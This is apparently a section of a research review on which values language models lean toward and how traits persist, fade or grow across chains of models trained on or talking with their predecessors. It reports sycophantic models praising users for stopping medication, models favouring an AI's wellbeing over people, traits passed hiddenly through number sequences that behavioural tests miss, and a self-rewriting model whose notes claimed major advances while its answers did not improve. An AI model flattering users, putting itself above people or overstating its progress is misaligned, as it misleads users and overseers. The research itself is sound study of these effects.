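Unreliable answers also make a leaning look weaker. Ceron and colleagues scored stances from −1 for consistent opposition to 1 for consistent support. Suppose a base model supports free childcare whenever it follows the question, but answers at random 80 percent of the time. It would score 0.2, the same as a reliable assistant that supports the policy in 60 percent of its answers. The stronger leanings of finished models may therefore reflect better question-answering as well as a change in values.

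Zhang and colleagues read the model's answer probabilities, which avoids invalid answers, but these probabilities can reflect which number or letter usually appears in that position. A more fundamental problem is that a base model predicts how the person filling in the survey would answer, and a different heading on the page could change which person it predicts.

#### Moral judgement without post-training

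Internal Coherence Maximization, an algorithm that Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, can get more consistent answers from base models. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied it to moral judgements in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They gave four base models a set of moral claims, such as that it is polite to quit a job without notice, and searched, without using human judgements, for the set of "true" and "false" labels that was most coherent according to each model. The search starts with a few random labels, then repeatedly proposes a new label, fixes contradictions, and tends to keep changes that make each label easier for the model to predict from the others.

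For all four models, the resulting labels agreed with people's at least 81 percent of the time on a collection of everyday moral judgements. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B did barely better than chance when asked directly. On a second benchmark, the method raised that model's agreement from 65 to 86 percent on commonsense morality, but only from 52 to 60 percent on comparisons of how pleasant two outcomes are. The method also did better than asking the post-trained versions of the models directly.

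So the distinction between acceptable and unacceptable conduct is already prominent in base models, which could make a goal such as "behave decently" simple for a pretrained network. But Alizadeh and colleagues measured agreement with human labels, which is closer to knowledge than to preference.

The table lists the main candidates and where they appear.

| Value or leaning | Models | Method | Shared or specific? |
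|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning policy views | Most larger assistants; weaker in base OLMo 3 and Falcon2 | Forced choices and political statements | Shared |
| Avoiding catastrophes such as nuclear war | All five models in Trhlik and colleagues | Forced choices in five contexts | Shared and stable across contexts |
| Dislike of coercive power for AI | Most larger models in Mazeika and colleagues | Forced choices | Largely shared, with exceptions |
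| Stimulation | 11 of 12 commercial and 4 of 10 smaller open models in Zhang and colleagues | Survey answers converted to ten values | Common in commercial models, but the measure is doubtful |
| Conformity among the top three values | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Same survey | Specific to Claude among the listed models |
| Favouring some countries over others | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral, Qwen, Claude | Forced choices | Direction differs by model and context |
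| Protecting an AI's wellbeing or values over people | GPT-4o; Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two contexts | Forced choices | Not shown to be shared; depends on context |
| Recognising common moral judgements | Four base models from the Llama, Mistral and OLMo families | Search for coherent labels | Shared, but shows knowledge more than preference |

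## Experiments that train each generation on the last one's output

Surveys give only indirect evidence of where a chain of models might end up. Several teams ran real chains in 2026, tracking either the structure of language or traits the researchers had implanted. Their results are therefore better evidence of how models change along a chain than of which values an ordinary assistant's chain would favour.

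### Ten generations from the same base model

Guo and colleagues ran chains of ten generations with two base models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each generation, the current model continued 50,000 short prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original base model on the results. They ran every chain five times with different random seeds.

Their main measure was compositionality, the extent to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. Pairs such as "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" raise the score because they describe the same kind of event in the same pattern. In LLaMA-2's chains, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by generation 3, then fell to 0.31 by generation 10. Guo and colleagues attribute the rise to the learners' preference for systematic text and the fall to the lack of pressure to communicate,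 as in the simulated naming game of Ren and colleagues. When a larger model kept only the 70 percent of passages that worked best for tasks such as answering questions, the score ended at 0.48. Keeping a random 70 percent made no real difference.

Other features changed steadily. The share of regular forms in a test set of verbs rose from 62 to 87 percent. Rhetorical questions faded within a few generations, while plain subject-verb-object sentences survived.

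The best evidence for an attractor comes from chains that started with artificial text in which every verb and sentence pattern was regular. Their compositionality score fell from 0.52 to 0.33, close to the 0.31 of the ordinary chains. The gap between the two kinds of chain shrank from 0.11 to 0.07 by generation 3 and to 0.02 by generation 10, a decline of roughly 16 percent per generation. Scores were also similar across the five random seeds, but that is weaker evidence, because chains that start from the same text could have similar scores at generation 10 even if they were all still moving toward a different score.

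Guo and colleagues fitted a curve in which the changes get smaller each generation, and estimated from it that 95 percent of the convergence happens before generation 17. Elsewhere they estimate 25 to 30 generations. But the share of regular verb forms rose by 2 to 3 percentage points per generation throughout, including the last three generations. The chains therefore show the direction of change more clearly than where it would end.

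### How sampling narrows the output

The models in these chains generated text at temperature 0.8 and excluded the least likely tokens, which made up the last 5 percent of probability. Both settings favour common forms in every generation, whatever the learner's prior. A temperature of 0.8 raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/0.8, or 1.25. Suppose a model writes "learned" 70 percent of the time and "learnt" 30 percent, and each successor copies its training data perfectly. The share of "learned" would be 74 percent after one generation, 93 percent after five and over 99.9 percent after ten, although no learner's prior favours either spelling.

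Compositionality at generation 10 was higher at temperature 1 (0.37) than at temperature 0.5 (0.24). Guo and colleagues treat a low temperature as a narrower bottleneck that speeds up convergence. But for ideal learners that sample from their posterior, a low temperature changes what the chain converges to, whereas a narrower bottleneck changes only how fast it converges. The endpoint of these chains therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the prior.

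Sampling can't explain everything, though. By generation 10 the models were writing "goed" and "swimmed". People rarely write these forms, so a sampler that favours common forms would remove them. The models must have extended the regular pattern to irregular verbs, which suggests a real bias toward uniform rules.

A separate ten-generation chain of GPT-2 models, described in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026), moved in a similar direction. Regular past tenses became 80 percent more common, and irregular ones fell by half. Hedging phrases rose by 44 percent, and exclamation marks almost disappeared. Tone can evidently shift along with grammar, and it is closer to a value than verb endings are.

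A fault in the sampling software can create a false attractor. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, studied what happens when the program vLLM receives one random seed for a whole batch of prompts. Every prompt then gets the same sequence of random draws, and reusing the seed repeats those draws in the next generation. Words sampled by chance become more probable through training and are then sampled again. Over three generations of StableLM-2-1.6B, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 98 to 15 percent, and one meaningless phrase appeared in every sample. When each prompt had its own seed, the share stayed above 99 percent. With separate seeds, five of the eight models tested drifted only slowly, while three became incoherent for other reasons.

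Liu and Han did not examine the chains of Guo and colleagues, which declined much more gradually. Researchers should still rule out this fault before inferring a prior from a chain's endpoint.

### Losing rare forms by chance

Forms can also disappear when the sampling is sound and no learner has a preference. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, analyses chains of n-gram models, which predict each word by counting what followed the last few words in their training text. If a word makes up a share p of the text and the model writes M words for its successor, the chance that the word is missing is

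(1 − p)^M

A word that occurs once in 100,000 words has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a text of that length. A simple n-gram model cannot write a word it has never seen, so the loss is permanent if each generation trains only on the last one's output. Rare words keep disappearing even though a word's expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next. The same process occurs in genes, where biologists call it genetic drift.

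This makes a prior harder to identify, because a rare kind of reply, such as a blunt "I don't know", may disappear from a chain even if the learners' prior doesn't disfavor it. A better test starts with two common attitudes in equal proportion. Drift should take some chains toward one and some toward the other, whereas a shared prior should take most chains the same way.

Riis proves these results only for n-gram models. A pretrained language model can still produce a phrase that is missing from its latest fine-tuning data, so losses from drift should be less permanent in Guo and colleagues' chains.

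### Implanted traits usually hold or fade

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, followed seven traits that are closer to values: sycophancy, misanthropy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, mystical bliss, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment in the form of risky financial advice. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.

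The researchers fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples of one trait. They then had that model answer questions about personal dilemmas, trained a fresh copy of the initial model on its answers, and repeated the process in cycles. In a second version, base models wrote and learned from free-form documents instead. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait from 1 to 100 on 12 test prompts. The researchers counted a run as amplification if the score rose at least 15 points above the first model's in the fourth cycle or later.

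Amplification was rare, occurring in 12 of the 270 document runs. When models learned from answers, traits mostly faded or stayed level, and with enough data the bliss trait persisted for at least 20 cycles without growing. Where traits did grow, small changes could stop the growth. Superstitious optimism grew in one chain whose first model had seen 24 examples, but adding two more examples made it fade almost to nothing. Roe and colleagues repeated several amplified runs with new random seeds, and the growth reappeared in 43 of 170 repeats that kept the original first model but in only 1 of 170 that retrained it.

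Many amplified models also stopped making sense, and one replied almost entirely in lucky emojis. The models amplified for sycophancy were a worrying exception, because they stayed fluent while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication.

These results weaken the case that a majority grows in every generation, which the single-round experiments on survey opinions had suggested. They don't rule it out, since picking one survey answer differs from writing a page of advice. Roe and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a political bias grew as GPT-2 trained on its own articles.

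### Is persistence a very slow return?

Under the convergence theorem, we would expect the trait to fade, because each cycle restarts from a model that barely has it. Persistence could still be consistent with the theorem, because a chain with a wide bottleneck returns to the prior slowly.

In the hopelessness experiments, 14 examples barely produced the trait and 18 pushed the score above 80 percent, so we can treat the prior against it as roughly equivalent to 16 examples. If a learner gives n examples a weight of n / (n + 16), it would keep 8 percent of the original trait after six cycles with 30 answers each. With 1,000 answers per cycle, it would keep 91 percent after six cycles, a loss that would be hard to distinguish from noise in the scores, and 73 percent after 20.

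The abrupt jump between 14 and 18 examples suggests that these models behave more as if they were switching between two hypotheses than averaging smoothly. Such a learner keeps a trait as long as each batch clearly contains enough evidence for it, and loses it soon after a batch falls short. That would explain why traits last a long time with plenty of data and disappear suddenly with little. It would also make a return to the prior too slow to detect in 20 cycles.

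Guo and colleagues saw clear movement with 50,000 passages per generation, while some of these traits held steady with a few hundred answers, so the number of examples alone doesn't explain the difference. Apart from the sampling settings, a likely reason is how many of the examples show the feature. Nearly every answer from a blissful model is blissful, but the verb "wring" may appear in only a handful of 50,000 passages. An ordinary assistant's reluctance to criticise probably appears at a rate between these two, so it might drift faster than an implanted personality, even in a chain with far more data.

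### Preference training that builds on itself

Roe and colleagues' third method was DPO. In each cycle, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. When training continued from the previous cycle's weights, traits grew under a wide range of settings, and the answers often stayed coherent. When each cycle restarted from the initial weights, the growth mostly disappeared. The one exception used an unusually aggressive training schedule, and its growth stopped after the second cycle.

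Keeping the weights from one generation to the next is not enough to make a trait grow. In a chain that kept its weights but learned from its own documents, no trait grew significantly. Preference pairs push each new model further in the direction the last one drifted. If the latest model is slightly more superstitious than the initial one, every pair rewards superstition, and the next model becomes more superstitious still. A company that keeps updating one assistant on user ratings could create a similar push toward flattery.

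Among the traits, bliss grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little. This might mean that the assistant's post-trained prior resists some traits more than others, but the scores for different traits are not directly comparable. These chains also used small data sets and a model with 4 billion weights.

### When a judge chooses what the next model learns

In July 2026, a researcher used Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B to measure how far a judge can shift a model's value by choosing which of its answers it trains on. The researcher first fine-tuned the models to prefer risky gambles or to describe their own coding habits as insecure. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge kept two, and the model trained on those. The researcher then measured the value on new prompts before the next round.

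The value tended to move to the average of the answers the judge had kept. This rule predicted the next measurement with an average error of 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.128 for assuming no change. Two numbers predicted what the judge would keep:

average of kept answers − average of all six ≈ spread × agreement

Spread is the standard deviation of the value among the six answers. Agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value. For example, if half the answers choose the risky gamble, with a spread of 0.4 and an agreement of 0.3, the share of risky choices should rise by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, to 62 percent. The formula works without another constant, probably because the best two of six draws from a bell curve are on average about 0.95 standard deviations above its mean, which is close to 1.

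A forecast based on first-round measurements predicted a run's final value with an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. The forecast did not use the value the learner would return to without a judge. If a strong prior had been pulling against the judge, the run's value would have kept falling short of the answers the judge chose. The judge's preferences were therefore the main force in these short runs, although a weak pull from the prior could still matter over hundreds of rounds.

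The learner's inclinations limit what the judge can select. If all six answers take the same risk, the spread is zero and the judge cannot select for more or less risk. In one run where this had happened, adding answers from the base model let the value move again. In another run, risk-taking had been rising with the base model as judge, and it fell when the base model was replaced by a rule that always picked the safest answer.

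The runs also ended at different points. In one set of runs that differed only in random seed, the judge's agreement with the value changed along the way, and some runs became more risk-seeking while others became less so. All of these results come from two small models and two implanted tendencies, and each of the two interventions was tried in only one run.

Selection also plays a large role in Riis's theory, which considers n-gram models that can look several words ahead. If these models publish everything they generate, the text converges to a state in which looking ahead no longer helps, because the patterns that made it useful have disappeared. If publication favors quality, correctness or novelty, some of those longer patterns survive indefinitely. The filtering experiment by Guo and colleagues is consistent with this, since selecting useful passages preserved structure and random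 selection did not.

A filter can also remove valuable material. Riis points out that publishing only finished proofs or working code hides the failed attempts that could teach a later learner how to search. The same could happen with conduct if a judge always picked a polished answer over one in which the assistant notices and corrects a mistake, because few examples of admitting error would remain.

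### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All these arguments assume that we can tell which examples carry information about a trait. Cloud and colleagues challenged this assumption in 2025 when they discovered subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A researcher tells a teacher model that it loves cats and asks it to continue sequences of random numbers. A program removes answers that contain anything except numbers. A student model trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers and is then more likely to say cats when asked for its favourite animal.

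Cloud and colleagues also proved why this can happen when teacher and student start with the same weights. A simplified version of the argument needs only one step of training. Let d_T be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, that change shifts the output by roughly J d_T, where the matrix J records how sensitive each output is to each weight. If the student takes one small step to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's output, its weights change by

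d_S = η Jᵀ J d_T

where η is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is then

d_T · d_S = η ‖J d_T‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so imitation on any input, including a list of numbers, never moves the student against the teacher's direction of change. If the two start with different weights, their matrices J differ and the argument no longer holds.

#### Different models and different training methods

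A shared starting point strengthens the effect but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small Pythia models on numbers generated by teacher models with a favourite animal. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97 percent of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did, by a median of 35 percentage points. When they had different starting weights and had read their pretraining data in a different order, 19 percent did so, and their median gain was less than one point. Preferences also passed between models with different architectures.

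In another experiment, student models learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, a common way to train a small model from a larger one. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on called a low-rank adapter, but Tang and colleagues produced it when they trained all 160 million weights of a model. The trait can also change when it passes to the student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colour preferences and found that a teacher's preference for one colour sometimes gave the student a stronger preference for a similar colour than for the original.

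#### Ten generations of numbers

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended this one-step experiment to a chain of models. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to favour owls. Each later generation was a fresh copy of the original assistant, trained only on numbers its predecessor generated. The first models mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal, the next generation in 56 percent of answers, and the tenth in 21 percent. The original assistant never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

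The researchers also measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted in the direction that separated the owl-loving teachers from the original assistant. At generation 10, more than half of this shift remained at one of the later layers. When they removed the default system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but the internal shift persisted. A behavioural test can therefore miss a trait that reappears in another context.

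The internal shift shrank by about 4.5 percent per generation at first and by 1.5 percent per generation later, whereas an ideal chain would lose the same fraction of its distance to the prior in every generation. Vo and colleagues can't tell whether the shift would eventually reach zero. They also chose two of the three chains because the teachers produced many usable number sequences, so a typical chain might lose the trait sooner.

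#### A wider bottleneck than it seems

Subliminal learning suggests that more information about a particular value passes through the bottleneck in a chain of assistants than a count of relevant examples would indicate. Few training examples involve, say, deleting a file, but under Bayes' rule even a number is evidence about a trait if teachers with the trait choose numbers in different proportions from teachers without it. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn in the same proportions, and in some Pythia models 40 to 92 percent of the effect survived. In OLMo models only 5 to 36 percent survived, so the order of the numbers or their fit with the prompt apparently mattered more there.

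A developer who removes every discussion of a value from the training data may therefore still let much of the information about it through the bottleneck. This hidden transmission seems strongest when every generation starts from the same base model. Researchers reset to the same base model to give every learner the same prior, so the reset may slow the return to that prior, which is what they hope to observe.

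### What each chain reset

| What passed to the next generation | Starting weights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 ordinary passages | Same base model | Different starting texts led to similar language |
| Answers or documents showing a trait | Same initial model | The trait usually held or faded |
| Preference pairs | Same initial model | The trait mostly did not grow |
| Preference pairs | Previous generation's | The trait often grew |
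| Number sequences | Same assistant | The trait faded slowly |
| Two of six answers, picked by a judge | Apparently the previous round's | The value followed the judge |

Chains that reset the weights between generations come closest to the theorem's setup, and none of them reliably amplified a trait. But every reset restored a model already trained on human text, so the endpoints cannot show how much the architecture alone contributed.

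None of these studies pretrained each generation from random weights on the previous generation's text and then measured the new model's values. Such an experiment could start two chains from human text with opposite leanings, such as stories about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. It would need plain sampling at temperature 1, a separate random seed for each document and no judge. Tice and colleagues spent roughly $35,000 per model. At that price, ten generations of two chains would cost about $700,000, plus the cost of sampling hundreds of billions of tokens for each generation.

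The main obstacle is that the models' text might become incoherent before their values settle. Adding the same human text to every generation would prevent this, but that text would then become part of the prior. A second pair of chains with a different architecture and the same added text would help separate the effect of the text from that of the architecture. If all four chains reached the same values, the shared text would be the likely source. If the final values differed by architecture, that would be the first direct evidence that a network's design affects the values a chain settles on.

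## Released models left to run on their own output

The easiest kind of chain to run involves no training. A program feeds a finished assistant's output back to it as the next input, so only text passes from one step to the next. Anyone who can use a model can run such a loop, and researchers have tried it on many commercial models that they could not have retrained. Because these loops start from a finished assistant, they are more useful for finding its leanings than for explaining where those leanings came from.

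### Claude in conversation with itself

Anthropic described the best-known case in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the tests it ran before release. The researchers connected two copies of the model, so each copy's reply became the other's next message. The opening prompt gave almost no direction, for example by telling the copies they had complete freedom. The researchers analysed the wording of 200 such conversations, each 30 turns long.

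Between 90 and 100 percent of the conversations quickly turned to consciousness or the nature of the models. The copies then thanked and praised each other at length. By turn 30, most conversations had moved on to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, rows of emojis or nearly empty messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average, and one transcript contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times. Anthropic calls this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor and says it emerged without intentional training. Anthropic gives the figure of 90 to 100 percent only for the philosophical opening, though later accounts sometimes apply it to the spiritual ending.

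The same drift appeared in automated audits that gave Claude specific jobs or roles, some of them harmful. About 13 percent of these interactions reached the spiritual state within 50 turns. In one, Claude began by planning a criminal network and ended by writing short lines of Buddhist vocabulary.

Copies that could end the conversation did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before any spiritual talk. The last stage may therefore be partly what the model writes when a conversation has finished but the program requires another twenty messages. That would explain the silence better than it would explain the Sanskrit.

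### How small leanings could add up

In *Claude Finds God*, Bowman and Fish, who work at Anthropic and had seen the pattern in their own experiments, discuss a popular explanation from the blogger Scott Alexander. On this account, fine-tuning teaches Claude to make a conversation slightly warmer and more curious. Most users don't return the extra warmth, but a second copy of Claude returns it and adds more. If each message were 5 percent warmer than the one before, the warmth after 50 messages would be more than 11 times its starting level.

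Bowman finds the amplification explanation about right. Fish accepts that two copies would push each other to some extreme, but is surprised that they reach this particular one so consistently. Simple amplification also predicts more of the same thing, such as ever deeper philosophy or ever wilder excitement, but the conversations change character several times and end in calm. A fuller account would have to explain why each stage leads to the next, and nobody has tested one.

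Later Claude models drifted toward other topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the most common topic in 200 self-conversations per model. It was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72 percent of conversations) and Claude Opus 4 (35 percent). The Opus 4 figure is compatible with the earlier report, because a conversation can touch on consciousness without having it as the main topic. Claude Opus 4.6 most often discussed whether its words were sincere or a performance (46 percent), and Claude Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself (50 percent). According to *Section 7* of the same notes, 55 percent of Mythos Preview's conversations ended with the copies repeatedly discussing their inability to finish.

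The endpoint can therefore change from one Claude model to the next. The cause of the change is unknown because, as Bowman points out, successive versions differ in their pretraining data, their fine-tuning and the weight given to each part of the fine-tuning.

### Why a conversation is not iterated learning

Each learner in iterated learning starts afresh, but both copies of a model in a conversation see everything since the first message, so the evidence accumulates. The closest match in the theory is the assistant that carried its beliefs from one round to the next.

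As with that assistant, an ideal Bayesian model would reach each ending with the probability it assigned at the start. If it gave a spiritual ending a 30 percent probability, 30 percent of its conversations would end that way.

Most of Claude Opus 4's free conversations turned spiritual. Either the model treated that as the likely course for two AI systems with nothing to do, or each reply exaggerated the tone of the message before it. Exaggeration better explains the audits, where a conversation about organised crime ended in meditation, an unlikely outcome for that subject. Falck, Wang and Holmes found a related fault in coin-flip predictions, where models' estimates shifted after they had read many of their own invented results.

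Consistent endings across hundreds of conversations are good evidence of a shared leaning, but the endings can be far more extreme than the leaning. By contrast, when Roe and colleagues passed a trait of mystical bliss through repeated rounds of fine-tuning, starting from the initial model each time, the trait persisted but did not grow.

### Debates within and between models

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for attractors in debates on 20 topics, such as zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty. One side was told to support a position and the other to oppose it. Most debates lasted 20 turns. Some were self-play, with the same model on both sides, and others paired two different models.

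To compare the debates, each reply was converted into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, and the average for the topic was subtracted. These numbers place each reply at a point in space, with similar replies close together. Self-play debates began in roughly the same place and moved toward different regions depending on the model. This also happened when neither side had a position to defend, and repeated runs with new random seeds returned to similar regions.

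#### How separate the regions are

Ko and Geiping measured the separation by taking the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model, then dividing it by the average squared distance of the model's own final replies from their centre. They count any score above 1 as separation, and the scores ranged from 1.5 to 4.1.

But this score can never be below 1. The average squared distance between two sets of points is the spread of the first set around its centre plus the average squared distance of the second set from that centre. Dividing by the spread therefore gives 1 plus a non-negative number. Two models with identical final replies would score 2. Four of the eight models scored less than 2, which means that the nearest rival's replies were closer, on average, to the centre of the model's region than the model's own replies were.

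A second statistic, the silhouette score, is 1 for cleanly separated groups and near 0 for groups that overlap. It was 0.07 when Ko and Geiping grouped the final replies by model and −0.03 when they grouped them by topic. The model evidently matters more than the topic, but replies from different models still overlap a great deal.

#### What the endings look like

The transcripts show the differences more clearly. Ko and Geiping describe how selected self-play debates developed:

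| Model | Late replies |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Comments on the conversation and attempts to break its pattern |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Short phrases about stillness and quiet appreciation |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Repeated declarations of agreement |
| GPT-4o mini | Mutual praise and thanks |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Near-identical paraphrases of one statement about responsibility |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Confident slogans, repeated word for word |

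Each row describes a single debate, but a judge model's scores support some of the contrasts across all the topics. For example, comments on the conversation made up 33 percent of Claude Haiku's argument and 12 percent of Qwen 3.5's.

Most of these endings reflect style more than values, and several are just repetition. We can't infer what GPT-4o mini would do for a patient from an exchange of compliments about medical marijuana. The models' stated positions are closer to values. When neither side had an assigned position, each model's support for the statements settled at its own level, with Grok 4.1 on the supportive side and Claude Haiku below the midpoint, and did not become steadily more extreme. A model's leaning can therefore persist through a loop without getting stronger, even as its style becomes exaggerated.

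#### Unequal pull

In the mixed pairs, the two models' final replies were on average 24 percent closer together than their self-play replies on the same topic. Some models moved further toward their partners than others. On a scale where 0 means a model ended where it does in self-play and 1 means it ended where its partner usually does, Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and Nemotron 0.59. GPT-4.1 nano moved furthest, at 0.67, but it had only one partner.

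Claude Haiku clearly pulled four of its five partners more than they pulled it, and its pairing with Qwen 3.5 was about even. Its partners also commented on the conversation more than they did in self-play. In one debate about phones in schools, Claude Haiku questioned whether the two sides had tested their agreement or were only reinforcing it. Gemini then praised the observation and started talking the same way.

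In Navarro and colleagues' simulations of learners with different priors, the learners that shifted least also had the most influence. If the same holds in larger groups of models, a group's habits could come mainly from the member that shifts least. However, Ko and Geiping tested only pairs, and a model that resists changes in style may not resist changes in conduct.

### One model family at several stages of training

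In February 2026, a researcher compared models from several developers by having each talk to itself for 30 turns, using five open-ended openings. Grok drifted into incoherent strings of words, while GPT-5.2 tended to design frameworks and procedures. When the opening asked for a conversation about climbing, the two copies of GPT-5.2 ended up repeating to each other that climbing grades are local. In another run, the instructions banned frameworks and decision trees, but the copies had built a branching decision procedure by turn 22.

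These differences, like those in the Trust Game, are evidence that architecture alone does not determine where a loop ends. But commercial models differ in so many other ways that comparing them cannot identify what does. The researcher therefore ran the same test on versions of the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 models saved at different points in post-training.

- During supervised fine-tuning, the copies traded stock assistant phrases. An early version repeated a list of the ways it could help, followed by a growing chain of postscripts. At step 6,000, all five conversations had become exact repetitions.
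- After preference optimisation, the conversations included a fantasy story and programming tutorials, with no common ending.
- Early in reinforcement learning, the copies discussed physics, gene editing and the vampire squid. By step 2,300, four of the five conversations had shrunk to brief, calm phrases about listening and being present.
- The released models covered varied topics, often with long farewells, and the researcher concluded that they had no clear attractor.

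This is the most direct evidence that post-training can change where a self-conversation ends. Versions from the same post-training run have the same architecture and start from the same base model, so neither can explain why their endings differ. The endings after supervised fine-tuning seem to reflect the lack of a task more than a value, since the model had learned to answer a user's requests and then received none.

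The calm phrases are harder to dismiss because they resemble the ending Anthropic found in a model from a different developer. Both models may have learned the style from similar human writing, from Claude transcripts on the web, or from judges that reward warmth. No one has tested these explanations.

The samples are very small, so a difference between four calm endings at one point in training and two at another could easily be luck. A version with a 50 percent chance of ending each conversation calmly would end at least four out of five calmly 19 percent of the time. The move from exact repetition in every conversation to varied topics is more convincing. Hundreds of conversations per version, with a fixed rule for classifying the endings, would show whether the later changes are real.

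### Rewriting chains

Some loops start afresh at each step, as in the children's game of telephone, where each player hears the message only from the previous player. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez and colleagues (2025) gave each call to a model only the text from the previous call and an instruction for producing a new one. They tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was. Attractors were stronger with open-ended instructions than with constrained ones, and stronger for toxicity than for length.

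This fits the theory of iterated learning well. A model that rephrases a text passes on nearly all of its content, which works like a wide bottleneck. An open-ended instruction lets more of the content change at each step, so the model's own inclinations have more influence. Toxicity is also closer to a value than length is. Post-training usually discourages toxic text, so we would expect a post-trained prior to pull strongly on toxicity.

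Other rewriting chains never settle on one text. Ko and Geiping cite *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that a model paraphrasing its own paraphrases ends up alternating between two versions. They also cite Tacheny (2026), who extended this work to prompts that tell the model to negate a text and found that prompt design strongly affects whether a chain's outputs narrow or keep varying.

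The chain that Griffiths and Kalish describe cannot alternate strictly between two texts. Once the chain has settled, the text a learner reads and the text it writes are independent samples from the same hypothesis, so neighbouring texts are at least as likely to match as texts from distant generations. Strict alternation would violate this, because every second text would be the same but neighbours would never match.

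The instruction to paraphrase may explain why a model alternates between two texts, since it requires the model to change the wording. If the model always rewords text A as text B, and B as A, it will go back and forth forever. In that case, neither text is evidence of what the model is inclined to write without the instruction.

### Models that write their own instructions

A chain can also pass on written principles. Stroganov (*When LLMs Modify Themselves*, 2026) built such a chain with six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Grok-4 and Gemini-3 Pro. Each model started with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions an assistant reads before a conversation. It drafted a new prompt, tried it out in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted it or declared that no further change was needed. The next step started with the adopted prompt and a handover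 note.

The task came in three versions. In one the model had no goal, in another it was asked for a happier version of itself, and in the third it was asked for a better version, with "better" left undefined. Each model did each version three times, for 54 runs in all, and a run was normally limited to 20 rewrites. The two Claude models declared themselves finished in all 18 of their runs, usually after a few rewrites. GPT-4o did so in one of its nine runs, and when Stroganov let one of the others continue past the limit, it was still rewriting at version 101.

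#### Shared values and family resemblance

Honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared in at least five of the nine runs of every model. Helpfulness did too, except in GPT-4o, where only four runs expressed it as a value. No model wrote a prompt that favoured deception, manipulation or the pursuit of power. Some values were more distinctive of particular models, such as humility about knowledge for Claude Opus, care and collaboration for GPT-4o, and playfulness for Grok.

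Stroganov also checked each final prompt for words from 14 groups, such as words about honesty or safety. The overlap between two prompts is the number of groups that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in at least one. It averaged 0.59 for two prompts by the same model and 0.48 for prompts by different models. If each prompt contained eight of the groups, two prompts by the same model would share about six, and two by different models about five. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the models' prompts are much more alike than distinct.

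#### Where the values came from

The three shared values were already present in the first prompt the models wrote, so the chain didn't have to move toward them. They are better described as the answer an assistant readily gives when asked what it should be like. Later rewrites often removed values as well as adding them. In 22 of the 54 runs, words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty appeared and later disappeared.

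Stroganov then asked five of the models directly about their values, without any rewriting. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to the other models' answers, by 0.03 to 0.17 on the overlap scale. Stroganov takes this as evidence that the values were "embedded in the base model", but "base model" here means the fully post-trained assistant with no system prompt. The comparison therefore indicates that the values predate the loop, but it cannot show whether they came from pretraining or post-training.

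The wording of the task also had a large effect. About 99 percent of prompts mentioned the user when the task was to improve, but only 31 percent did when the task was to become happier. One Claude Sonnet run on happiness finished with just eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Gemini never finished that task. In one run it adopted a series of characters, including a weaver and a gardener. Each criticised the one before, and the same few recurred.

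#### Stated values and conduct

The experiment included only a limited test of whether the new prompts changed the models' behaviour. For a sample of rewrites in the improvement task, Stroganov generated answers to the same question under the old prompt and the new one. The model, still using the old prompt, then judged which answer was better without being told which prompt had produced each. It judged each pair twice, in both orders, and a preference counted only if the model chose the same answer both times.

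For GPT-4o, none of 20 comparisons between the old and new prompts' answers produced a stable preference, although the rewrites spanned its 101-version run and their notes described major advances. For GPT-5.1, the old prompt's answer won eight comparisons and the new prompt's won three. A chain can therefore keep producing new statements of principle while its behaviour stays the same or gets slightly worse.

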